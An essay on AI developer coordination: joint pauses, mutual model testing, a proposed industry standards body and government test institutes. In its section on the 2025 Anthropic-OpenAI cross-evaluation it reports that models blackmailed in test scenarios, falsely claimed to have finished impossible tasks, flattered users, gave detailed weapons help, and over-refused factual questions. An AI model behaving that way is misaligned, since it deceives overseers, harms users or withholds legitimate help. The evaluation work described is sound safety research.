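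Public pressure also works badly when the public can't see whether anyone has stopped. A recent example is Anthropic's delay of its next training run from November to January, although no failed test prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see the day training starts. But Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule really changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic alone still decides when the pause ends, so a rival that waited for it would depend on Anthropic's judgement. The company will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory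 in January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

An agreement obliges the other companies to stop related work when one company's model fails a test. If the companies sign in pairs, they have to word this trigger carefully. Suppose A has an agreement with B, and B has one with C, but A and C have none. When A's model fails, B has to stop. C has to stop only if its agreement with B also covers failures at other companies, and C may never have agreed to stop work because of A's tests. A single agreement among all five companies avoids this problem, but they must then agree on what counts as related work and how to end a pause, perhaps by a vote.

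The length of the pause matters too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a voluntary pause between two leading AI powers whose computing power keeps growing while they comply. The distance from the agreed limit to the next level of capability stays the same, but more computing power lets a side that cheats cover it faster, so cheating becomes more tempting over time. In the paper's example, the two sides can sustain voluntary cooperation until month 18.9. Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, would have to last five years. The example concerns states, and its numbers don't transfer to companies, but developers that keep buying chips during a pause would face the same problem. A long pause may therefore need inspection or a limit on computing power, even if a simple agreement is enough for a short one.

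A shared auditor is a neutral hub, an outside body that all five developers hire to test their models. When A's model fails, the auditor tells B to E to stop, without telling them how the model works, and can use the same test to decide when work may resume. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already had this kind of access at one company, Anthropic, which invited it to review internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A shared auditor would need the same access at five rivals and would have to keep each one's secrets from the other four.

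Joint pauses also make each developer stop needlessly more often. Suppose that each developer tests one model a year and that a test wrongly fails a safe model 5 per cent of the time. A developer that pauses only when its own model fails would stop needlessly in 5 per cent of years. If any failure stops all five developers, the figure rises to about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). A shared auditor can reduce this by repeating a doubtful test before telling the other developers. That is harder if each developer reports its results directly to its rivals.

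Only a legal requirement covers a developer that refuses to sign. In November 2026 Amodei proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He also wanted mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, so the hub would be the government or a body acting under its authority. As WPXI describes it, the proposal would stop A if A's model crossed a threshold, but A's findings would not obviously require B to stop. A law for coordinated pausing would therefore need an extra rule. The proposal would also leave developers abroad free to continue.

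The choice depends partly on how much the developers fear that reaching an agreement will expose them to competition claims. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. A written agreement to pause would support such a claim more than parallel public statements do, while a statute requiring a pause would support it less than either.

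### A leading developer as the hub

A leading developer may already have the influence over members that a neutral auditor has to earn. The closest historical comparison is the alliances the United States built in East Asia. It signed separate treaties with Japan in 1951, South Korea in 1953 and Taiwan in 1954, although in Europe it had joined many allies in one organisation, NATO.

The political scientist Victor Cha attributes the difference to the American wish for control. *Powerplay* (Cha, 2010) defines a powerplay as an unequal alliance designed to give the larger partner as much control as possible over the smaller one's actions. The leaders of South Korea and Taiwan were firm anti-communists, but both hoped to retake lost territory and might have dragged the United States into a war. Washington felt it could not abandon them because it feared that if one country fell to communism,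 others would follow. So it made them depend on American aid and adjusted the aid when they misbehaved. In a 2016 talk, transcribed as *Powerplay* (Cha and Myers), Cha recounts how Eisenhower held back a shipment of planes to Taiwan until its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, promised to stop funding guerrillas in Burma. He adds that such attempts did not always succeed.

The partners gave up a lot in return for protection. According to Cha's 2016 book, also called *Powerplay*, the United States controlled South Korea's right to use force, restricted Taiwan's purchases of arms and, until 1960, could put down disturbances inside Japan without Japan's consent. The partners also had little reason to deal with one another, since each got what it wanted from Washington. Cha thinks this is one reason Japan was slow to reconcile with its neighbours.

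Izumikawa, in *Network Connections and the Emergence of the Hub-and-Spokes Alliance System in East Asia* (2020), disputes the claim that the United States wanted separate alliances in the region. He finds from American records that it pursued a multilateral alliance in Asia until the early 1960s. He argues that the allies pressed for strong ties with the United States because those gave them far more security than ties among themselves, and that as those ties improved, the allies needed each other less. Even Cha's account partly supports this view, since Australia, New Zealand and Japan all turned down an American proposal for a wider grouping. Both scholars agree that separate alliances gave the United States more influence than a common one would have. If Izumikawa is right, a hub can gain that influence without planning to.

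Cha draws a more general rule from the case. A great power that wants to control small ones does best with separate deals, because a multilateral body would dilute its influence and require it to consult them. Small powers that want to restrain a great one do better with a multilateral body. By the same reasoning, A would offer separate agreements to C, D and E, and those three would do better to ask for a joint one.

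Cha and Izumikawa write about states, so applying their work to AI developers is an inference. Part of that inference seems sound. A could share its safety tools or computing power on condition that partners follow its testing rules, and withdraw them from a partner that doesn't. It would have a motive, because a serious accident at D could lead to public anger and new laws that affect A too. A might even accept the hub's loss in the connections model, since it would gain control over its partners in return. And if C, D and E each got good tools from A, they would have less reason to build any together.

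But A is in a weaker position than the United States, which faced no friendly rival of similar strength. If C dislikes A's terms, it can make an agreement with B instead. South Korea also needed American troops to deter an invasion, and few developers need another developer's safety tools that badly. Finally, A's partners compete with it for customers, so they may reasonably suspect that its rules are meant to slow them down.

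The greatest difference is where the danger comes from. The United States used its alliances to restrain small partners that it considered reckless. In AI, the leading developer's models are likely to be the most dangerous, and a hub leaves A unchecked while it checks everyone else. Partners could ask for an outside evaluator inside A as part of their agreements, but each may have too little to offer in return when it negotiates alone. A hub is therefore much better suited to spreading good practice from A to less careful developers than to pacing development at the frontier.

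### Starting in pairs and merging later

Founders can start with one structure and change it later. A and B can sign within weeks, learn which definitions work and then invite the others. America's Asian alliances changed in roughly this way. According to Cha's talk, some of the pairs grew into groups of three or four countries after the Cold War, mostly to deal with practical problems such as the 2004 tsunami and North Korea's nuclear weapons. The change took about four decades, though, and the separate treaties remained.

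The connections model provides one possible reason why merging may be slow. Suppose five developers sign one pair at a time and end up in a ring, in which A is linked with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, and E with A. At *c* = 0.4, the ring yields 3.5 in total, while a star would yield 3.8. But no developer gains by dropping a link, because it would save 0.4 and lose about 0.56 of value. No two developers gain by adding a link, because each would give up 0.4 for an extra 0.25. They can reach the star only if several of them change their agreements at the same time.

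The first two developers, A and B, can make it easier for a third, C, to join later. They can use definitions and tests that others could adopt unchanged, and set a fixed expiry date for their agreement so that they will have to renegotiate anyway when C is ready. They can also combine their arrangements one task at a time, perhaps starting with accident reports, which a hub can pass on without much loss, and keeping joint experiments in pairs.

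| Conditions | Shape they favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three developers matter most, and the work needs close technical contact | Pairs | Other developers can't enforce the promises |
| There are many developers, links are costly, and the information keeps its value when passed on | Neutral hub | Members must pay for it, and the largest payer may gain influence |
| Rivals won't show each other test results but would show an outsider | Neutral hub acting as shared auditor | One mistaken result can stop everyone |
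| One developer is far ahead and controls something the others can't get elsewhere | Leading developer as hub | Nobody checks the hub |
| Smaller developers want to restrain a leader, or each promise depends on several others | Common body | Agreeing on one text takes time |
| A developer whose participation is essential refuses to join | Government hub backed by law | Developers abroad may escape it |
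| Two developers are ready now and the rest are undecided | Pairs first, then a hub or common body | The early partners may see little reason to merge |

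## Drawing up an agreement between two developers

Two developers can start small by testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025 and published their results on the same day, 27 August. Their reports include a lot about what went wrong, which makes them useful to anyone drafting a similar agreement.

### The 2025 cross-evaluation

| | Anthropic tests OpenAI | OpenAI tests Anthropic |
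|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Access | Public API, with some filters relaxed | Public API, with some filters relaxed |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Conflicting instructions, tricks to get round safeguards, invented facts, scheming |

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through an API, the channel programmers use to build a model into their own software. Both companies relaxed some filters outside the model so that the tester could see how the model itself responded to harmful requests. Otherwise, each had roughly the access of a paying customer. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because that model didn't work with its testing software (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues,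 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*).

For its largest test, Anthropic had one Claude model play the user in long conversations and another score the replies. The scores for misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. On most tests o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially on misuse. When background instructions encouraged it, they gave detailed help with things like bombs and drugs, often after a simple request. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. In a separate set of invented scenarios, o3 blackmailed someone in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent, but Anthropic had to alter the scenarios for these two models, so the figures can't be compared with those for the others.

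OpenAI (2025) tested both companies' models in 13 scenarios designed to elicit scheming, such as falsely claiming to have finished an impossible programming task. It ran each scenario 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall. On factual questions without web search, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's models answered more questions correctly but also made up more answers.

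Both companies warned against reading the results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its main testing software for Claude, and OpenAI's models struggled with it. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6 per cent of conversations. OpenAI asked 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguised forms each, and an automatic grader scored the Claude reasoning models slightly below OpenAI's own. After reading a large sample of the apparent failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which often marked polite refusals as failures.

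The exercise could not have stopped a dangerous release, because each company tested only models that the other had already released. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after Anthropic had finished testing and before either report came out. Neither report mentions a duty to fix what the other company found, to hold back a later model or to repeat the exercise. Both companies reported improvements in their newer models, but each relied on its own measurements.

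Bowman and colleagues welcomed the precedent but expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and the tester has to work with unfamiliar models. Anthropic saw more promise in publishing its tests so that anyone could run them. Published tests would reach more developers than an agreement between two, although a developer could train its models to pass them.

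### A commercial dispute in the same month

On 1 August 2025, less than four weeks before the reports came out, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic complained to WIRED that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry.

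Anthropic said OpenAI could keep its access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The joint reports also came out, so the dispute did not end the cooperation. But a public statement is weak protection for a tester, because the company can change its mind. Two developers that test each other's models through ordinary customer accounts risk losing access in a dispute about something else.

Safety testing is also hard to separate from product research. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI's comparisons of Claude with its own models covered coding and creative writing as well as self-harm and defamation. If OpenAI learns that Claude handles a question about self-harm better than its own model, it can use that to make its model safer, and the safer model may also sell better. An exemption for "safety evaluations"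 is therefore of little use until the two companies agree which tests count and who may see the results.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to assist a rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, but only if the rival is a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". This promise goes much further than joint testing. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that the promise might typically apply once the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

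The reasoning is sound, because the last stage of a race leaves the least time for safety work, and a leader whose closest rival has become its helper can slow down. But OpenAI named no outside judge, so it would decide for itself whether the other project had the right values, took enough care and was close enough to success.

Suppose developer A had made this promise and thought B had a 55 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. If A put its own chance at 60 per cent, it could say that B wasn't ahead. B might disagree with both figures, but A would have no signed agreement with B. Even if A accepted that the promise now applied, it could count anything from a few safety papers to all its computing power as assistance.

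The word "AGI" makes this worse. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that he personally thought "we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. If he is right and OpenAI was first, no other project can reach AGI before it, so the promise no longer applies to anyone. OpenAI had already removed a similar condition from its contract with Microsoft. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments were to end once it was judged to have reached AGI, but since April 2026 they run through 2030 regardless of its technical progress.

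OpenAI's promise to stop and assist was still in its Charter in August 2026. The Charter had gained some legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) about its restructuring. Under the memorandum, OpenAI's new for-profit company will publish the Charter, described there as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, lists the promise as having survived along with the rest of the Charter.

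This backing probably wouldn't help B. Only OpenAI and the Attorney General are parties to the memorandum, and a court might well hesitate to turn a general principle into an order to assist a particular company. OpenAI must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice of certain changes, but not of changes to the Charter. Altman (2026) neither repeats nor withdraws the promise in *Our principles*. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, which is much less than agreeing to stop competing. OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

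### Seven terms and the failures they prevent

A and B can try to avoid these problems in their own agreement. The periods and percentages in the rest of this section are illustrative.

| Term | What A and B could agree | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models and dangers they test, and what a developer must do after a bad result | A serious finding changes nothing |
| Access | Which version the tester gets, with which filters off, and whether before release | The tester examines a model that is not the one that matters |
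| Confidentiality | Who may see methods and results, and no use of them in products | A safety test becomes product research |
| Publication | Both publish by a fixed date, leaving out details that would help criminals | The company with worse results buries them |
| Right of reply | The tested company gets the results 14 days early and can respond, but can't block them | A faulty test damages a company unfairly |
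| Duration | One year, with a review after each major release | The tests fall behind the models |
| Exit | 60 days' notice, and tests already under way continue | A company cuts off access when it expects a bad result |

If the agreement is meant to change what either developer does, its scope matters most. A and B can start without promising to pause. A could agree to answer each serious finding within 30 days and say what it will change, and B could then repeat the test on the next version. Someone other than A would then at least check whether A's fix worked.

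They also need to agree in advance what counts as serious, using something both can measure. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI suggested comparing models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A and B could use a figure like that to decide when extra testing begins, provided they measure it on the same text in the same way. For disputes the figure can't settle, they could name an arbitrator when they sign, because it will be much harder to agree on one after A's model has failed.

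Access before release is the hardest term to negotiate, because it shows B what A is about to sell. B could give A its tests to run, but A would then know the questions and could train a model to pass. B's staff could instead run the tests on A's premises and take away only the results that the agreement covers. This is slower than using an API, and A may still prefer to show an unreleased model to an outside auditor. Outsiders can also help in smaller ways. Apollo Research helped OpenAI design its scheming tests, and Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn helped to facilitate the 2025 exercise. OpenAI thought that government institutes could help to standardise such tests.

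OpenAI's trouble with its automatic grader is a good reason to give A a right of reply. Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged their results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. But if A can postpone publication until it is satisfied with the report, it can block unfavourable findings. It is better to fix the publication date and print A's objections next to B's findings. Even then, two companies about to publish findings on each other may both be gentler than an outsider would be.

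The simplest way to stop a commercial dispute from ending the safety tests is to keep test accounts separate from commercial ones. If B breaks A's commercial terms, A can then close B's commercial account and leave its test account open. A may still want to suspend testing at once if B steals its data, so the agreement should list the few breaches that allow this. Lawyers will also have to check every term against competition law, since A and B are rivals.

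### Several pairs and unequal partners

If B also signs an agreement with C, its promises to A and C can conflict. Suppose B has promised A that it will explain how it obtained any bad result, so that A can reply properly, and has promised C that it will keep C's test methods secret. B then uses one of C's methods on A's model and finds a serious flaw. It can't give A a full explanation without breaking its promise to C.

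Definitions can also differ between agreements. Suppose A and B call a result serious when a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs, but B and C set the figure at 1 per cent. If a model at B misbehaves in 3 per cent of runs, C is entitled to an answer but A is not. B's staff would have to keep track of both standards. A and B can reduce this problem by promising to offer any later partner the same text.

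The weaker partner often has little say in that text. Suppose D, a small developer, would benefit greatly from A's testing expertise, while A has little to gain from D's. A can ask to test D's unreleased models while letting D test only the models that A already sells. D may accept because the alternative is no agreement. D's position is weaker still if its products run on A's models. Crouse reports that earlier in 2025 Anthropic had also cut off access for Windsurf, a company that makes programming tools, after rumours that OpenAI might buy it. D would be reluctant to publish a damaging finding about a supplier that could cut off its access too.

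### When A and B agree but C does not

Even a fair agreement between A and B lets C gain on them while they test. Suppose C is five months behind. A and B agree to hold back each new model for three months while they test each other's work, and they make no other progress during that time. C is two months behind after the first model and a month ahead after the second.

A and B can therefore keep the agreement for one model without losing the lead, but not for two. They could limit it to one model and renew it only if C joins, or they could let each other release early if C gets too close. If they allow early release, the exception should depend on something both can see, such as C releasing a model that scores above a stated level on a named test.

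We can estimate how much safety the agreement adds in the meantime by assuming that each developer's new model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, that testing halves this chance, and that accidents at different companies are independent.

| Situation (illustrative) | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| Nobody tests | 5.9% |
| A and B test, C carries on as before | 4.0% |
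| All three test | 3.0% |
| A and B test, C rushes and doubles its own risk to 4% | 5.9% |

If C carries on as before, A and B achieve about two-thirds of the reduction that all three could achieve together. If C instead cuts its own testing to take the lead, the whole benefit disappears. A and B should therefore find out how C is likely to react before they announce a delay. They could also offer C their test methods, which might lower C's risk even if it doesn't join.

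In practice C may be several companies, some of them abroad. OpenAI acknowledged that its own pause in September set it back against competitors, according to People Matters. OpenAI's *AI policy window* argues that technical work inside individual labs won't be enough, partly because the risks will not stay within a few frontier developers. It calls for shared standards, including on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, makes a more detailed proposal that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. One reason it gives is that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones, which A and B can't prevent by themselves.

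## Setting up a central hub

A hub can set standards for a whole industry if enough developers accept its authority, which two developers can't do on their own. Three of the largest developers were planning such a body in late 2026, and the American and British governments already run institutes that test models under voluntary agreements. The weakness these hubs share is that developers hand over their models by choice and can stop when a test goes badly.

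### Hassabis's proposal

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Google DeepMind was holding similar talks about its own models. Its co-founder, Demis Hassabis, thought such ad hoc arrangements could not last, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026).

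In July Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a permanent standards body. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a body that an industry runs to set and enforce rules for its members, in this case under a government regulator. The AI version would work as follows:

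1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as frontier-class, and all other models are exempt.
2. Developers of frontier-class models voluntarily share them with the body up to 30 days before release. It tests whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards.
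3. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier-class model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

In the second step, "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model three days before launch would comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gives the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger promise. The third step has no date, and Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests are good enough. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio criticised the voluntary start. Kahn reports that he understood the practical case for it but wanted a precise plan for making the scheme mandatory.

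Hassabis had shown the plan to almost every major developer before he published it. Altman called it thoughtful, and Musk called it a good starting point. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. Amodei wanted something stronger, an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models. According to Axios, he and Hassabis agreed that Washington should regulate them and differed mainly over who should hold the authority.

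### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a joint body before Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, The Straits Times reported. Almost everything else known about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified their account.

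The companies originally wanted federal oversight. In July, Bloomberg reported, also citing unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA. Stan writes that the plan stalled because a draft executive order had too little support inside the administration. 李 attributes this more to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. The companies decided to go ahead without government oversight and tentatively named their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

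As 李 describes the plan, the authority would have four tasks:

- It would support outside testing of models before release.
- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made.
- It would certify independent auditors.

None of these tasks requires the hub to have the authority to test models, and the working group had not decided whether the hub should test them. Some members wanted it to add to the tests the US government already runs, because they doubted the government had the resources to keep up.

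Membership was also undecided. The working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-weight developers, although the authority could bring them in later if their models reached its thresholds. Nobody had explained what would happen to a developer that joined and then broke the rules. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an older industry group, doubted that another organisation would solve much, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new body.

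The three companies hoped to open the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December, so claims that it is already operating look premature.

The authority may open too late for one of its tasks, certifying auditors. On 3 December the White House met the six companies that signed its voluntary accord in September, including all three of the authority's founders. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. If the authority starts certifying auditors in 2027, its founders will already have chosen theirs. It would then have to start by either approving those choices or telling the companies that fund it to choose again.

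### Where FINRA and INPO get their power

American securities law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that leaves or is expelled can't keep doing that work. The law also requires FINRA to get the SEC's approval for most rule changes, and lets the SEC overturn FINRA's penalties.

A law can force companies to join a hub without making the hub strict, and critics say that FINRA is still too gentle. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it, according to Kahn. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay one occasionally than comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, according to the consultancy SLCG, which counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG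 advises lawyers in disputes over investments, so it may not be a neutral judge.

In the American nuclear industry, the hub's power came instead from the risk that companies shared. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). All of them joined, though no law required it. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains that another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every plant in the country, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran theirs.

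INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other companies, and grades what they find. At closed meetings, the chief executives learned how their plants compared, and few wanted to be near the bottom in front of their peers. The industry's joint insurer also took INPO's findings into account.

INPO also needed a regulator behind it. For years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Rees's account suggests that pressure from peers worked partly because everyone knew what the regulator could do if that pressure failed.

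| Source of power | FINRA | INPO | AI body run by industry alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to join | Yes, by law | No, but every operator joined | No |
| Regulator behind it | SEC | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None with a formal role |
| Insurers | Little role | Joint insurer uses its findings | No role in the plans so far |
| Pressure among chief executives | Little role | Strong | Possible, but they compete for the same customers |

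Some of INPO's advantages would carry over to AI. When the government froze Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI restricted its next launch too, although nobody had frozen its models. What happens to one developer can therefore affect the others to some extent, so developer A would have a good reason to help a hub inspect developer D.

Most nuclear operators in the 1980s sold electricity in their own regions, so one could lend an engineer for another's inspection without helping a competitor. An AI developer inspected by another developer's researcher would be showing its unreleased model to a rival. A hub for AI would therefore have to rely more on permanent staff, which costs more, and would lose some of the pressure that comes from being inspected by peers.

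The larger gap is the lack of a regulator. The US government has shown that it can stop a release, but it has no duty to act on the authority's findings. If A failed a test and released its model anyway, the other members could complain and the authority could perhaps expel A, but A would still be free to sell the model. Hassabis expects prestige to help, because being tested would mark a company as one of the leaders. Prestige may attract developers that expect to pass, but it is unlikely to stop one that has just failed from leaving.

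The founders could write the membership contract so that the authority may publish a member's failed tests. Large customers and insurers could also ask for the authority's certificate before they sign with a developer. These measures would be weaker than FINRA's power to put a firm out of business, and an executive order probably would be too. FINRA's power rests on a securities statute, so Congress would likely have to pass a new law before anyone could require AI developers to join.

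### Government institutes as hubs

A government institute already has state backing, but it can't necessarily give orders. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. The UK's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also tests models that developers share voluntarily. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly ran pre-release tests of what Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 could do in biology, cyberattacks and software development.

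Governments are well placed to test for some dangers because their scientists can use weapons secrets that no company should hold. This is why Hassabis wants his standards body to work with the US National Laboratories on national security. A public institute also doesn't need fees from the companies it tests.

A central hub needs money and protection from politicians, and the American institute had trouble with both in 2026. It has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. If we assume for illustration that each specialist costs $500,000 a year, CAISSI's whole budget would pay for 20 people and no computing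 power.

The center has also struggled to keep a director. In April the government hired one and fired him within days because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The head of the parent institute has also run the center since then.

CAISSI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some observers thought this might bring the center more attention and money, while others feared that officials would soften findings to please the technology industry.

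A hub is less effective if it doesn't report on its tests, even if the tests are excellent. Suppose A and B each have an agreement with CAISSI, and B is willing to delay its next model as long as A's has been properly tested. If CAISSI publishes nothing, B doesn't know whether A's model passed, failed or was never submitted. The institute may learn a lot about both models without giving either developer any reason to trust the other. A government that has separate agreements with developers therefore needs some way to tell each one what the others have done, even if it leaves out the details.

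The British institute is better placed to publish, but a developer can release a model in the United States without the institute's approval. Governments can at least avoid duplicating the work. The UK government coordinates a network, founded in November 2024, whose members compare ways of testing advanced AI. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. If two institutes use the same method, a developer could reasonably ask one to accept the other's result.

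### Who should pay and who should sit on the board

Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money for a standards body, since such a body needs expensive experts and a lot of computing power. The founders then have to divide the cost. Suppose developers A to E have a combined revenue of 1,000 units and the hub costs 10 units a year.

| Developer (illustrative) | Revenue | Equal fee | Equal fee as share of revenue | Fee at 1% of revenue |
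|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 5 |
| B | 300 | 2 | 0.7% | 3 |
| C | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | 1.2 |
| D | 50 | 2 | 4.0% | 0.5 |
| E | 30 | 2 | 6.7% | 0.3 |

With equal fees, E pays almost 17 times as large a share of its revenue as A does. A fee of 1 per cent of revenue removes that disparity, but A then provides half the budget. If A threatens to leave after a bad result, the hub's managers have to consider redundancies while they decide what to do about A's model. Industries usually capture their regulators through this kind of financial dependence, without bribery.

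The founders can weaken the threat by committing their fees several years ahead. They could also build up a reserve. Ten units would cover A's missing 5 units a year for two years, long enough to cut spending gradually or find other funding. A small government grant would help too, although CAISSI's experience is a warning against relying on one.

Those who fund the hub can influence it more directly through board seats. Hassabis told Axios that independent experts should hold a majority of seats, with the rest going to industry, government and open-source developers. This is sensible but probably not enough. FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry members, but its critics still think it serves the industry.

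Whoever appoints the independent members, or can remove them, can strongly influence their decisions. If A, B and C appoint all the experts for one year at a time, an expert who wants another term has a reason to avoid opposing them. A university or scientific academy could instead nominate the experts for a single term of five or six years. The board's voting rules also matter, especially for decisions to stop a release.

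It may also be hard to find experts without ties to the developers. 李 reports that candidates for scientific adviser to the planned authority included Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISSI. Barnes runs METR, the evaluation group that Anthropic had invited in, so the authority might have to decide whether to certify her organisation. Others under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science adviser. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, to be chief executive. According to 李, the group had not yet formally contacted everyone on its list.

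A rule against hiring anyone who has worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models. A more practical rule would keep former employees off cases about their old company for a few years and make them sell their shares in it. The hub would also need to pay well enough that its staff don't treat the job as a way to get hired by a developer.

### What the hub may test and publish

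A hub can run tests itself or certify auditors to run them. Certification is cheaper, but it usually lets each developer choose its own auditor. If five certified auditors compete for a developer's business, one with a reputation for failing models is unlikely to win it. The hub can fix this by assigning an auditor to each developer and paying the auditor from the common budget.

A hub that runs tests itself has its own evidence. Hassabis acknowledges that it would at first have to rely on developers to help design the tests. He wants it eventually to write secret tests, so that no developer can train a model to pass them.

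The hub's staff also need to see every step an AI agent takes, not only its final answer. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking would record a success even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way. For an unreleased model, seeing every step requires much closer access than an ordinary customer has.

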